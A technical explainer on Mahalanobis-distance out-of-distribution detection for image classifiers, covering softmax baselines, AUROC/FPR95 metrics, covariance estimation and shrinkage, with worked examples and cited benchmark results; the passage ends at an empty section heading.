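# Mahalanobis-distance out-of-distribution scores on learned representations, and what AUROC comparisons of detectors show

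## Out-of-distribution detection and the terms it uses

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when a model receives an input unlike its training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list of classes, and the detector's task is to flag images that show none of those classes. One common family of detectors uses the numbers a neural network computes for an image just before it chooses a label. These detectors measure how far those numbers lie from those computed for the training images, often with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the training values spread in each direction. Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, a single figure for how well a detector's scores separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

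The familiar inputs have a name too: in-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

### A classifier without a "none of these"

ImageNet-1K, usually just "ImageNet", is the standard large collection of labelled photographs for image classifiers. It has a thousand classes. Bagel is one of them and donut is not. For each image $x$, a network trained on ImageNet computes a thousand raw numbers, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_{1000}(x)$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

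$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

A classifier's probabilities for its listed classes add up to one whatever the image shows. If donut is not on the list, the classifier therefore has to label a photograph of a donut as something else, often a bagel.

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested eleven detection methods with a large set of networks. The combination with the lowest average error was a Mahalanobis detector on a Vision Transformer, an image network of the transformer type also used in language models. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images, this detector also accepted 84% of the donut images and 98% of the Galápagos fur seal images, all of which it should have flagged as out-of-distribution. The network tended to label the fur seals as sea lions.

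The classifier's own confidence is not much of a safeguard either. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a network on small photographs from ten classes, such as airplanes, birds and trucks, and tested it on pictures of house numbers. The network's top class probability averaged 80% on the house numbers and 95% on test images from the ten training classes.

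They also proved that, for a large class of networks built from ReLU units, confidence can approach one as inputs move away from the data. ReLU units replace negative values with zero. A network built from them divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. For almost any input $x$, the scaled input $\alpha x$ eventually stays inside one region as $\alpha$ grows. The gap between the largest logit and the others then keeps growing, and the softmax pushes the top probability towards one. Real images have bounded pixel values, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. But it shows that these networks do not automatically become less certain far from their training data.

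### Embeddings as a cloud of points

The embedding, or feature vector, written $\phi(x)$, is the list of numbers a network computes just before its final classification layer. Its length depends on the network. SwinV2-B, one of the transformers that *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examines, computes 1,024 numbers per image. The final layer only computes each logit as a weighted sum of the embedding's entries plus a constant. Most of the processing that separates one class from another happens before that layer, so the embedding is a natural place to look for unfamiliar inputs. The backbone is the trained network that produces the embedding, with its architecture, its pretraining data and any later fine-tuning.

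An embedding is a point in a space with one axis for each of its numbers. The training set forms a cloud of these points, and a few ideas from statistics describe its shape.

The mean $\mu$ is the centre of the cloud, the average of each coordinate. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes the spread around that centre. For every pair of coordinates it holds the average product of their deviations from the mean:

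$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\phi(x_i)-\mu)(\phi(x_i)-\mu)^T$$

The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix are the variances of the individual coordinates. A large positive entry off the diagonal means that two coordinates tend to be high together. With 1,024 coordinates, the matrix has over half a million distinct entries, too many to read directly. It is easier to understand through its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions through the cloud of data points, chosen so that positions along different directions are uncorrelated. The eigenvalue of each eigenvector is the variance in that direction.

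Two coordinates are enough to see how this works. Suppose each has variance 5 and the covariance between them is 4:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are the two diagonals, $(1,1)$ with eigenvalue 9 and $(1,-1)$ with eigenvalue 1. The cloud is a long ellipse, with a standard deviation of 3 along the rising diagonal and 1 along the falling one. A new point 3 units from the centre along the rising diagonal is ordinary, because it is only one standard deviation out. A point 3 units out along the falling diagonal is three standard deviations from the centre, and few training points are near it. Both points have a Euclidean distance of 3 from the centre, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 3.

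A Gaussian, or multivariate normal distribution, is a probability model determined completely by its mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Its density is highest at the mean and falls off in ellipses (ellipsoids in higher dimensions) whose axes point along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. Fitting a Gaussian to embeddings means computing $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ and assuming that the embeddings have no other structure that matters, which may not be true of real embeddings.

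### The parts of a post-hoc detector

A post-hoc detector is one added to a trained network without retraining it. Müller and Hein explain that such detectors are the usual choice in practice because the strongest networks are pretrained on huge datasets, some of them not public, and few users could repeat that training.

The backbone turns an image into an embedding, and a detector that works on embeddings compares it with a fitted reference, a summary of the training embeddings that the developer computes once in advance. For a Mahalanobis detector, the summary consists of means and a covariance matrix, while a nearest-neighbour detector keeps the training embeddings themselves. The comparison gives a score $s(x)$. If the score reaches a threshold $\tau$, the detector rejects the image as OOD. Otherwise, the classifier's label stands. Rejection can mean calling a human, moving a machine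 into a safe state, or giving no prediction.

In evaluations, researchers typically set the threshold using only ID images, so that 95% of them pass. This requires no examples of OOD inputs, which is useful because developers cannot list beforehand the unfamiliar inputs a system will meet.

Papers differ on which inputs get the higher score. Müller and Hein give it to familiar inputs, while Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) give it to unfamiliar ones in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of some forty detection methods. From here on, a higher score means that an input is more likely to be OOD, and published scores that use the opposite convention have their signs reversed.

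### The softmax baseline

The standard point of comparison does not touch the embedding explicitly at all. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed reading the classifier's largest probability and treating a low value as a warning. Written so that higher means more likely OOD, the score is

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k(x)$$

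where MSP stands for maximum softmax probability. The detector needs no fitted reference beyond the classifier itself, and costs almost nothing to run.

A classifier's top probability can help detect out-of-distribution inputs even when it is far too high as a measure of confidence, because a detector only needs scores that differ between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%, but real digits generally got higher values still. They found the same pattern across their tests on images, text and speech, though it was weak where the new data closely resembled the old.

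When Bitterwolf and colleagues compared detectors seven years later, many newer methods did not consistently improve on the baseline across networks.

### Reading AUROC and FPR95

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counting one half. Suppose four ID images score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two OOD images score 3.5 and 5. The OOD image scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 87.5%. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Reversing the sign of every score and swapping the roles of the two groups leaves the value unchanged, so published AUROCs can be read the same way whether a paper's scores are meant to be higher for OOD or for ID inputs.

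The softmax baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel reached an AUROC of 90% for handwritten digits against noise and 95% for a ten-class photograph classifier tested against pictures of scenes. It reached only 61% for a grammar tagger trained on newspaper text and tested against weblogs, which are rather similar in style to newspapers.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass. Lower is better. The 84% for donuts above is an FPR95 for a single class of object. Published figures are not always comparable, because Zhang and colleagues define the rate the other way round, as the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. The two definitions can give different numbers for the same detector, whereas AUROC is the same whether ID or OOD is treated as the positive class.

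AUROC and FPR95 can also make the same result look very different. In the house-number experiment of Hein and colleagues, softmax confidence separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 85.0% but an FPR95 of 78.3%. House numbers usually received lower confidence than CIFAR-10 photographs, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the photographs also accepted most of the house numbers.

### The datasets that recur

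- CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs in 10 classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-100 has the same format and size but 100 classes, and often stands in as the unfamiliar data for a CIFAR-10 classifier (or the reverse).
- SVHN consists of digits from photographs of house numbers.
- ImageNet, in the 1,000-class version, has about 1.2 million training photographs.
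- NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") contains 5,879 photographs in 64 classes, which Bitterwolf and colleagues checked one by one for ImageNet objects.

### New classes and new styles

Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. Semantic shift introduces new classes, while covariate shift keeps the same classes but changes how the images look, through lighting, blur, artistic style or a different camera. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a driving system, which faces semantic shift when it encounters a bicycle for the first time and covariate shift when it works at night after working only by day. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images $P(x)$ while the relation $P(y \mid x)$ between image and label stays fixed.

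Most work on OOD detection aims to flag only semantic shift. A blurred photo of a dog should not be flagged, because it still shows a dog and a good classifier should label it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the mainstream view and names exceptions such as medical imaging, where a cautious system should reject anything that departs from its training conditions. The word "distribution" is a little misleading, because blurred photos of dogs come from a different distribution of images, yet the usual benchmarks would count them as ID.

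Detectors do not separate new classes from new styles very well. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argued that existing methods respond largely to style, though they are meant to find new classes. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by adding corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known classes to the in-distribution test images. With a ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network), the softmax baseline's AUROC against the harder group of OOD datasets fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. The OOD images were the same in both tests, so the AUROC fell because the detector gave high OOD scores to familiar objects in unfamiliar styles.

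### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes in meaning and style, while far-OOD inputs plainly differ from them. For example, a picture of a *Tyrannosaurus rex* is near-OOD for an ImageNet classifier because ImageNet contains triceratops. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) includes such a picture in a test set of images chosen to fool a ResNet-50. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near and SVHN is far. The two CIFAR sets come from the same larger image collection, so they differ in little but their classes, whereas SVHN's house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 in both content and appearance. *COOkeD* (2025) defines near-OOD data as having only a semantic shift and far-OOD data as also having a significant covariate shift.

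One would expect far-OOD inputs to be easier to catch, and usually they are. The softmax baseline results of Zhang and colleagues, averaged over the datasets in each group, include an exception:

| Training data | Network | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 85.2% |

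With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the far group, supposedly the easier one, is harder for this detector. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that there is no obvious line between near and far, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets by how well detectors performed on them, and placed NINCO in the near group on that basis. The gap in the ImageNet row is therefore partly a result of the sorting, and is not independent evidence that resemblance to the training classes makes detection hard.

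## Computing the Mahalanobis score from embeddings

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed scoring an image by the Mahalanobis distance from its embedding to the nearest class of training images. The softmax baseline instead uses only the classifier's largest probability.

### From training images to a score

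The developer needs a trained network and its labelled training images.

1. Run every training image $x_i$ through the network and record its embedding $\phi(x_i)$, a list of $d$ numbers, together with its class label $y_i$.
2. Average the embeddings of each class. For a class $c$ with $N_c$ images, the class mean is

   $$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i)$$

3. Subtract from each embedding the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix from all $N$ differences:

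   $$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c)(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c)^T$$

4. Invert $\Sigma$.
5. For a new image $x$, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:

   $$s(x)=\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^T\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

A high score means the image is far from every class. Squaring the distance does not change the ranking of images, so it does not affect AUROC or FPR95.

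The matrix in step 3 is the shared covariance. Müller and Hein point out that it equals the average of the classes' covariance matrices, weighted by each class's share of the training images. It describes the spread within classes and excludes the differences between class means.

### Two classes and two test points

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers and that each class has four training images. The first class has embeddings at $(2, 0.5)$, $(2, -0.5)$, $(-2, 0.5)$ and $(-2, -0.5)$, and the second class has the same four points moved six units to the right. The class means are then $(0,0)$ and $(6,0)$, and the shared covariance and its inverse are

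$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

If the developer had measured the differences from the overall mean $(3,0)$ instead, the variance in the first direction would have been 13 rather than 4, because it would have included the gap between the classes.

A test point at $A=(3,0)$ lies halfway between the classes, and its squared distance to either mean is $3^2\times0.25=2.25$. A second test point, $B=(0,1.5)$, has a squared distance of $1.5^2\times4=9$ to the first mean and $6^2\times0.25+9=18$ to the second. So $A$ scores 2.25 and $B$ scores 9, even though $B$ is closer to its nearest mean in Euclidean distance (1.5 versus 3). If a class follows a two-dimensional Gaussian, 95% of its points have a squared distance below about 6 from the class mean. A threshold of 6 would accept $A$ and reject $B$.

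### From Gaussian classes to a softmax

Lee and colleagues justified the score with a link between Gaussian classes and the softmax function. Suppose that the embeddings of class $c$ follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and that class $c$ makes up a share $\beta_c$ of all inputs. Bayes' rule gives the probability of class $c$ for an embedding $\phi$:

$$P(y=c\mid\phi)=\frac{\beta_c\,\mathcal N(\phi;\mu_c,\Sigma)}{\sum_k\beta_k\,\mathcal N(\phi;\mu_k,\Sigma)}$$

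The density $\mathcal N(\phi;\mu_c,\Sigma)$ is a constant times the exponential of minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance. The constant depends only on $\Sigma$, so it cancels. Multiplied out, the exponent is

$$-\tfrac12\phi^T\Sigma^{-1}\phi+\mu_c^T\Sigma^{-1}\phi-\tfrac12\mu_c^T\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels as well. What remains is

$$P(y=c\mid\phi)=\frac{e^{w_c^T\phi+b_c}}{\sum_k e^{w_k^T\phi+b_k}},\qquad w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c,\quad b_c=-\tfrac12\mu_c^T\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log\beta_c$$

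This is a softmax over weighted sums of the embedding's entries, the same form as the final layer of an ordinary classifier.

The derivation gives a reason for using the same covariance matrix for every class. With a different matrix for each class, the first term would not cancel, and the class probabilities would depend on squares and products of the embedding's entries, which an ordinary final layer does not compute. In the NIPS reviews of the paper (2018), one reviewer objected that Lee and colleagues did not justify this choice.

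The same reviewer doubted that the Gaussian assumption was reasonable at all, and here the derivation is less help, because it runs in one direction only. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance produce a softmax, but a softmax classifier need not have Gaussian embeddings. To see why, keep the softmax probabilities $P(y=c\mid\phi)$ fixed and pick any overall density $p(\phi)$ for the embeddings. Bayes' rule then gives class densities

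$$p(\phi\mid y=c)=\frac{P(y=c\mid\phi)\,p(\phi)}{P(y=c)}$$

that are consistent with exactly the same classifier. Almost none of these choices are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues claimed only that the features "might" follow Gaussian distributions.

The two test points show that a softmax can assign high probability to one class even when a point is very far from both. If both classes are equally common, the Gaussian model gives $A$ a probability of 50% for each class and gives $B$ a probability of 98.9% for the first class. The softmax baseline would therefore rank $A$ as more likely than $B$ to be out-of-distribution, while the Mahalanobis score does the reverse. Moving $B$ up to $(0,150)$ leaves its class probabilities unchanged but raises its Mahalanobis score to 90,000.

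Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, called the assumption of a shared covariance matrix implausible for real classifiers. The final layer multiplies the embedding by a weight vector for each class, so the embedding's direction from the origin largely determines the label. The embeddings of each class therefore tend to spread out from the origin in a different direction, which gives the classes different covariance matrices. Kamoi and Kobayashi showed this pattern in a classifier of handwritten digits with two-dimensional embeddings.

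To support the Gaussian assumption, Lee and colleagues classified test images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and got about the same accuracy as the softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This is decent evidence that the fitted model puts the boundaries between classes in the right places, but much weaker evidence that it is accurate far from all the classes, where a detector has to work. Later tests also found that the embeddings of some networks are clearly not Gaussian. The derivation therefore mostly explains why researchers tried the score, and the case for using it depends on how well it detects out-of-distribution inputs.

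### The full detector of 2018

The five steps above are the core of Lee and colleagues' detector, which also used earlier layers of the network, a small change to the input image, and a learned weighting.

A convolutional network processes an image in a series of blocks, and each block outputs a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers. Lee and colleagues averaged each map to a single number, so a block with $F$ maps gave an embedding of length $F$. They fitted class means and a shared covariance separately for each block.

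For a test image, the detector first finds the nearest class $\hat c$ in block $\ell$. It then changes the image slightly:

$$\hat x=x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x d_\ell(x,\hat c)\big)$$

Here $d_\ell(x,\hat c)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance in that block, and the gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how each pixel affects it. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, in the direction that brings the image closer to class $\hat c$. The detector then runs the changed image through the network and records its distance to the nearest class as the block's score $s_\ell$. Lee and colleagues reported that changing the image this way separated ID from OOD images better, but they did not explain why, as the reviewer noted. ODIN, an earlier detector, similarly changes the image to raise the probability of the predicted class, and also flattens the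 softmax by dividing the logits by a constant.

The final score is a weighted sum over blocks, $\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell s_\ell$. Lee and colleagues chose the weights with logistic regression, which learns to separate two groups. In their main experiments, one group was OOD images from the dataset under test, so the weights were fitted using examples of what the detector was supposed to reject.

They measured what each part contributed with a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and with SVHN as the OOD data:

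| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 89.88% | 67.53% |
| ODIN | 96.65% | 13.45% |
| Mahalanobis, last embedding only | 93.92% | 45.49% |
| Mahalanobis with the input change | 98.30% | 7.74% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 98.37% | 8.55% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 99.14% | 3.58% |

The plain Mahalanobis score beat the softmax baseline but lost clearly to ODIN. Either addition alone put it ahead of ODIN. With both, the detector beat ODIN on every pair of datasets that Lee and colleagues tried, sometimes by a lot. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, it rejected 91.4% of scene photographs at the 95% threshold, while ODIN rejected 41.2%. Lee and colleagues also reported strong results on adversarial inputs, which are images that an attacker alters to mislead the classifier.

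These results come from small images and the convolutional networks of the time, and much of the original method is no longer used. Researchers now mostly compute the score from the last embedding alone, as Müller and Hein note. *MahaVar* (2026) still starts from last-layer class means and one pooled covariance, and *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) fits the same quantities to the ImageNet training set. This simpler version has no $\varepsilon$ and no layer weights, so it needs no OOD images for tuning. But it performed worse than ODIN in 2018, and the early headline figures do not apply to it.

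Some work still uses several layers. *TrustMix* (2026) averages the distances computed at intermediate blocks, such as the four main stages of a 152-layer ResNet, and reports that in deep networks this average gives a better signal than the last layer alone.

### Too few embeddings for the covariance

Estimating a mean is easy compared with estimating a covariance matrix. A matrix for embeddings of length $d$ has $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries, or about 2.1 million when $d=2{,}048$. The errors matter because the score uses the inverse. In terms of the eigenvectors $u_j$ of $\Sigma$ and their eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, the squared distance to a class mean is

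$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\big(u_j^T(\phi(x)-\mu_c)\big)^2}{\lambda_j}$$

The Mahalanobis score weights the squared deviation along each direction in inverse proportion to the variance in that direction. With few embeddings, the smallest estimated eigenvalues of the covariance matrix tend to be too small. If an estimate is a tenth of the true value, that direction gets ten times the weight it should.

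Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, drew training and test points from the same Gaussian, fitted a mean and covariance to the training points, and compared the Mahalanobis distances of the two sets. The test points lay farther from the fitted model than the training points, and the gap grew with the number of dimensions.

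The size of the gap follows from standard results. For any data, the average squared distance of $n$ training points from a single Gaussian fitted to them is exactly $d$, as long as the covariance has an inverse. For new points from the same Gaussian, the expected value is

$$d\cdot\frac{n+1}{n-d-2}$$

With $d=2{,}000$ and $n=5{,}000$, roughly the feature dimension of a large ResNet and the number of training images in one CIFAR-10 class, the squared distance of new in-distribution points averages about 3,340 instead of 2,000, which corresponds to a distance of about 58. With $n=20{,}000$, the average falls to about 2,220, or a distance of about 47. This is consistent with the simulations, from which Maciejewski and colleagues concluded that OOD points became recognisable only beyond a distance of about 62 with $n=5{,}000$ and 50 with $n=20{,}000$.

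A developer who set the threshold on the training embeddings would reject almost every new image in such a case, including familiar ones. Setting it on held-out ID images fixes this, but the random error in $\Sigma^{-1}$ remains and blurs the difference between ID and OOD inputs. In another simulation, Maciejewski and colleagues used two classes of 1,000 training points each in 2,000 dimensions, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score with a shared covariance fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. A detector that compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours stayed above 80%. This setup is close to the worst case for the Mahalanobis score, because 2,000 points around two estimated means leave the covariance matrix just short of invertible. With 10,000 points per class, the Mahalanobis score performed much closer to the other detector.

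*Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives a more extreme case. It fitted the distance to the very long raw features of a network that outlines organs in MRI scans. The fitted matrix described little beyond the training scans, so the average distance was about 1,200 for those scans but 1.47 billion for new ID scans and 1.52 billion for OOD scans.

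For ImageNet, by contrast, the same kind of calculation for a shared covariance gives an expected gap of well under 1%, using about 1.28 million images, 1,000 class means and embeddings of length 1,024. So a shortage of data cannot be the reason when the standard score fails on an ImageNet network.

### Repairing a singular matrix

A covariance matrix computed from $N$ points has variance in at most $N-1$ directions, or $N-C$ if the points are centered on $C$ separate class means. If this limit is smaller than the embedding dimension $d$, some eigenvalues are zero, so the matrix is singular and has no inverse.

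Software often substitutes a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and gives the remaining directions a weight of zero. This can hide outliers. Suppose every training point in the two-class example had a second coordinate of exactly zero. The covariance would be $\mathrm{diag}(4,0)$ and its pseudo-inverse $\mathrm{diag}(0.25,0)$. Point $B$, which differs from the training data only in the second coordinate, would score 0, the most in-distribution score possible.

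Shrinkage is a better repair. It mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma+\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I,\qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues, so $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/d$ is their average. Shrinkage moves every eigenvalue a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards that average and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. In the example, $\alpha=0.1$ turns $\mathrm{diag}(4,0)$ into $\mathrm{diag}(3.8,0.2)$, which raises $B$'s score from 0 to 11.25.

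Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, tested this on chatbot requests, where the detector should flag kinds of request the system does not handle. They trained a language model with 768-dimensional embeddings on only five examples per class, 60 in total. With the covariance computed from those 60 examples, the AUROC was 85.0%. When they computed it from about 30,000 examples, using the same network, the AUROC rose to 98.9%, with most of the gain coming from the first 400 examples. So the embeddings already separated the two groups well, and the poor covariance estimate had lowered the AUROC.

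Shrinking the covariance estimate recovered much of the loss without the 30,000 additional examples, which a developer with only 60 would not have. In the main comparison on the same dataset, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 85.1% to 94.4%, compared with 92.1% for the softmax baseline. Keeping only the diagonal of the covariance matrix did almost as well, at 93.9%. The benefit disappeared when data were plentiful, as the plain and shrunken estimates both gave 96.1% with 1,500 examples from 150 classes of another dataset.

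Talur and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ at 0.1 for these results. The Ledoit–Wolf estimator computes $\alpha$ from the data to minimise the expected squared error of the matrix. It performed about the same in their tests. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) uses it in a detector that scores individual objects within an image.

Another approach is to drop the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, as *ReMaD* (2026) does. That also prevents division by tiny numbers, but it assumes the discarded directions contain only noise.

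### One covariance or one per class

A shared covariance matrix has the big advantage of pooling data from all classes. ImageNet has only about 1,280 training images per class, so with embeddings of length 1,024, a separate covariance matrix for each class would make new images of that class appear, on average, about five times as far from the class mean in squared distance as the training images.

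A shared covariance matrix ignores real differences between classes. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, computed a covariance matrix for each of ImageNet's thousand classes from the embeddings of a Vision Transformer. These matrices differed from each other consistently more than simulated matrices that varied only by chance around a single true covariance. A class with above-average variance in one coordinate also tended to have it in most others, so some classes are more spread out overall. Under a shared covariance, ordinary images from a spread-out class get high scores, while images that fall outside a compact class can still get low ones.

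Linderman and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the model estimates a covariance matrix for each class but pulls it towards the shared matrix, with a strength learned from the data. An infinitely strong pull gives back the shared covariance, and a weak one leaves the class estimates almost independent. Full matrices could still overfit long embeddings, so the team also tried diagonal matrices.

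Maciejewski and colleagues compared simpler options on real images, using two convolutional networks, a ResNet-101 for CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 for CIFAR-100. The table gives the AUROC for four ways of measuring the distance to the nearest class mean. The diagonal version uses each class's variances but ignores its covariances.

| Training data | OOD data | Euclidean | Diagonal | Shared covariance | Covariance per class |
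|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.0% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 78.2% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75.2% | 85.9% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 65.7% | 69.4% |

No version is best throughout. Lee and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance did better than the Euclidean distance on a smaller ResNet, but here the Euclidean distance is ahead in three of the four rows. In the second row, the shared covariance was estimated from 50,000 images and largely removed the gap between training and test distances seen with the separate matrices, yet it gave the worst AUROC of the four. Maciejewski and colleagues emphasize the shortage of data, which explains their simulation results well, but their benchmark shows that a better-estimated covariance can produce a worse detector.

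### Computing cost

The method takes little compute or memory for embeddings of ordinary length. For $d=1{,}024$, the covariance matrix has about a million entries and takes up roughly 4 megabytes. The developer inverts it once per network.

Scoring becomes faster with a transformation called whitening, which *ReMaD* describes. The developer finds a matrix $W$ with $W^TW=\Sigma^{-1}$ and multiplies every class mean by it in advance. A new embedding then needs one multiplication by $W$, after which the Mahalanobis distance is an ordinary Euclidean distance:

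$$(\phi-\mu_c)^T\Sigma^{-1}(\phi-\mu_c)=\lVert W\phi-W\mu_c\rVert^2$$

In the two-class example, $W$ halves the first coordinate and doubles the second. Point $A$ moves to $(1.5,0)$ and $B$ to $(0,3)$, and their squared distances from the origin are 2.25 and 9, as before. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) found that the Mahalanobis score adds negligible time per image. The score's memory use does not grow with the training set, unlike that of a nearest-neighbour detector.

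Long embeddings make the method slow and memory-intensive, because the covariance matrix takes storage proportional to $d^2$ and inverting it by the usual methods takes time proportional to $d^3$. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) reports that a desktop processor could estimate a covariance matrix for 10,000 dimensions within a few minutes, but that the time rose abruptly beyond that. For the MRI network with the billion-fold distances, the inversion took about 2.6 hours, the inverse filled 75.5 gigabytes, and each distance then took about two seconds to compute.

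The means and covariance must also be recomputed whenever the network's weights change. *Open-Set Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (2022) required OOD detection at every training step, and rejected the Mahalanobis distance partly because recomputing them takes a pass over all the labelled images.

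## Which directions of the embedding carry the signal, and the relative score

The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum with one term for each eigenvector of the shared covariance matrix. Looking at the terms separately shows which directions in the embedding space distinguish OOD inputs from ID inputs. Two papers did this and reached opposite conclusions, and the second proposed a modification called the relative Mahalanobis score.

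### One term for each direction

Number the eigenvectors $u_1,\dots,u_d$ of the shared covariance $\Sigma$ from the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ to the smallest $\lambda_d$. The squared distance from an embedding to a class mean is then the sum from the previous section:

$$(\phi-\mu_c)^T\Sigma^{-1}(\phi-\mu_c)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{a_j^2}{\lambda_j},\qquad a_j=u_j^T(\phi-\mu_c)$$

The projection $a_j$ is the distance between the embedding and the class mean along direction $u_j$. Dividing $a_j^2$ by the variance $\lambda_j$ gives the square of that distance measured in standard deviations. In the two-class example, the first direction contributes 2.25 for point $A$ and 0 for point $B$, while the second contributes 0 for $A$ and 9 for $B$.

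If each training embedding is compared with its own class mean, each direction's term in the score averages exactly 1 over the training set. A direction therefore contributes as much to the typical score as one with a thousand times its variance. This is the main difference from the Euclidean distance, where the directions with the largest variance make up most of the total.

The eigenvectors give only one way of dividing the distance into terms. *AP-OOD* (2026) shows that any $d$ linearly independent vectors $w_j$ with $\sum_j w_jw_j^T=\Sigma^{-1}$ give the same total but different terms. Eigenvectors are convenient because they are perpendicular and the projections onto them are uncorrelated. But a claim that the signal lies "in the small-variance directions" is specific to the eigenvector division, and a different division is more useful for understanding the relative score.

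### How a clear signal gets lost in the sum

If the embeddings of each class follow a Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance from an ID embedding to its true class mean is a sum of 1,024 independent terms. Each term is the square of a standard normal variable, so it has mean 1 and variance 2. The squared distance therefore averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\times1{,}024}\approx45$.

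Suppose that OOD embeddings differ from ID embeddings in just one direction, by five standard deviations. Scoring on that direction alone would separate the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 99.9%. But in the full sum, that direction adds only 25 to an average of 1,024, or about half of the sum's standard deviation, and the AUROC drops to about 65%. With 100 directions instead of 1,024, the AUROC would be about 87%. The other directions do not favour either group, but their random variation hides the difference, an effect called dilution here.

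Small deviations in many directions, by contrast, add up. If the variance of the OOD embeddings is 10% higher in every direction, any single direction gives an AUROC of only about 52%. But the sum over all directions rises by about 102 on average, more than two standard deviations, and gives an AUROC of about 94%. So the Mahalanobis score is good at finding inputs that are slightly unusual in a great many directions, but rather poor at finding those that are very unusual in only a few.

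### House numbers and the small-variance directions

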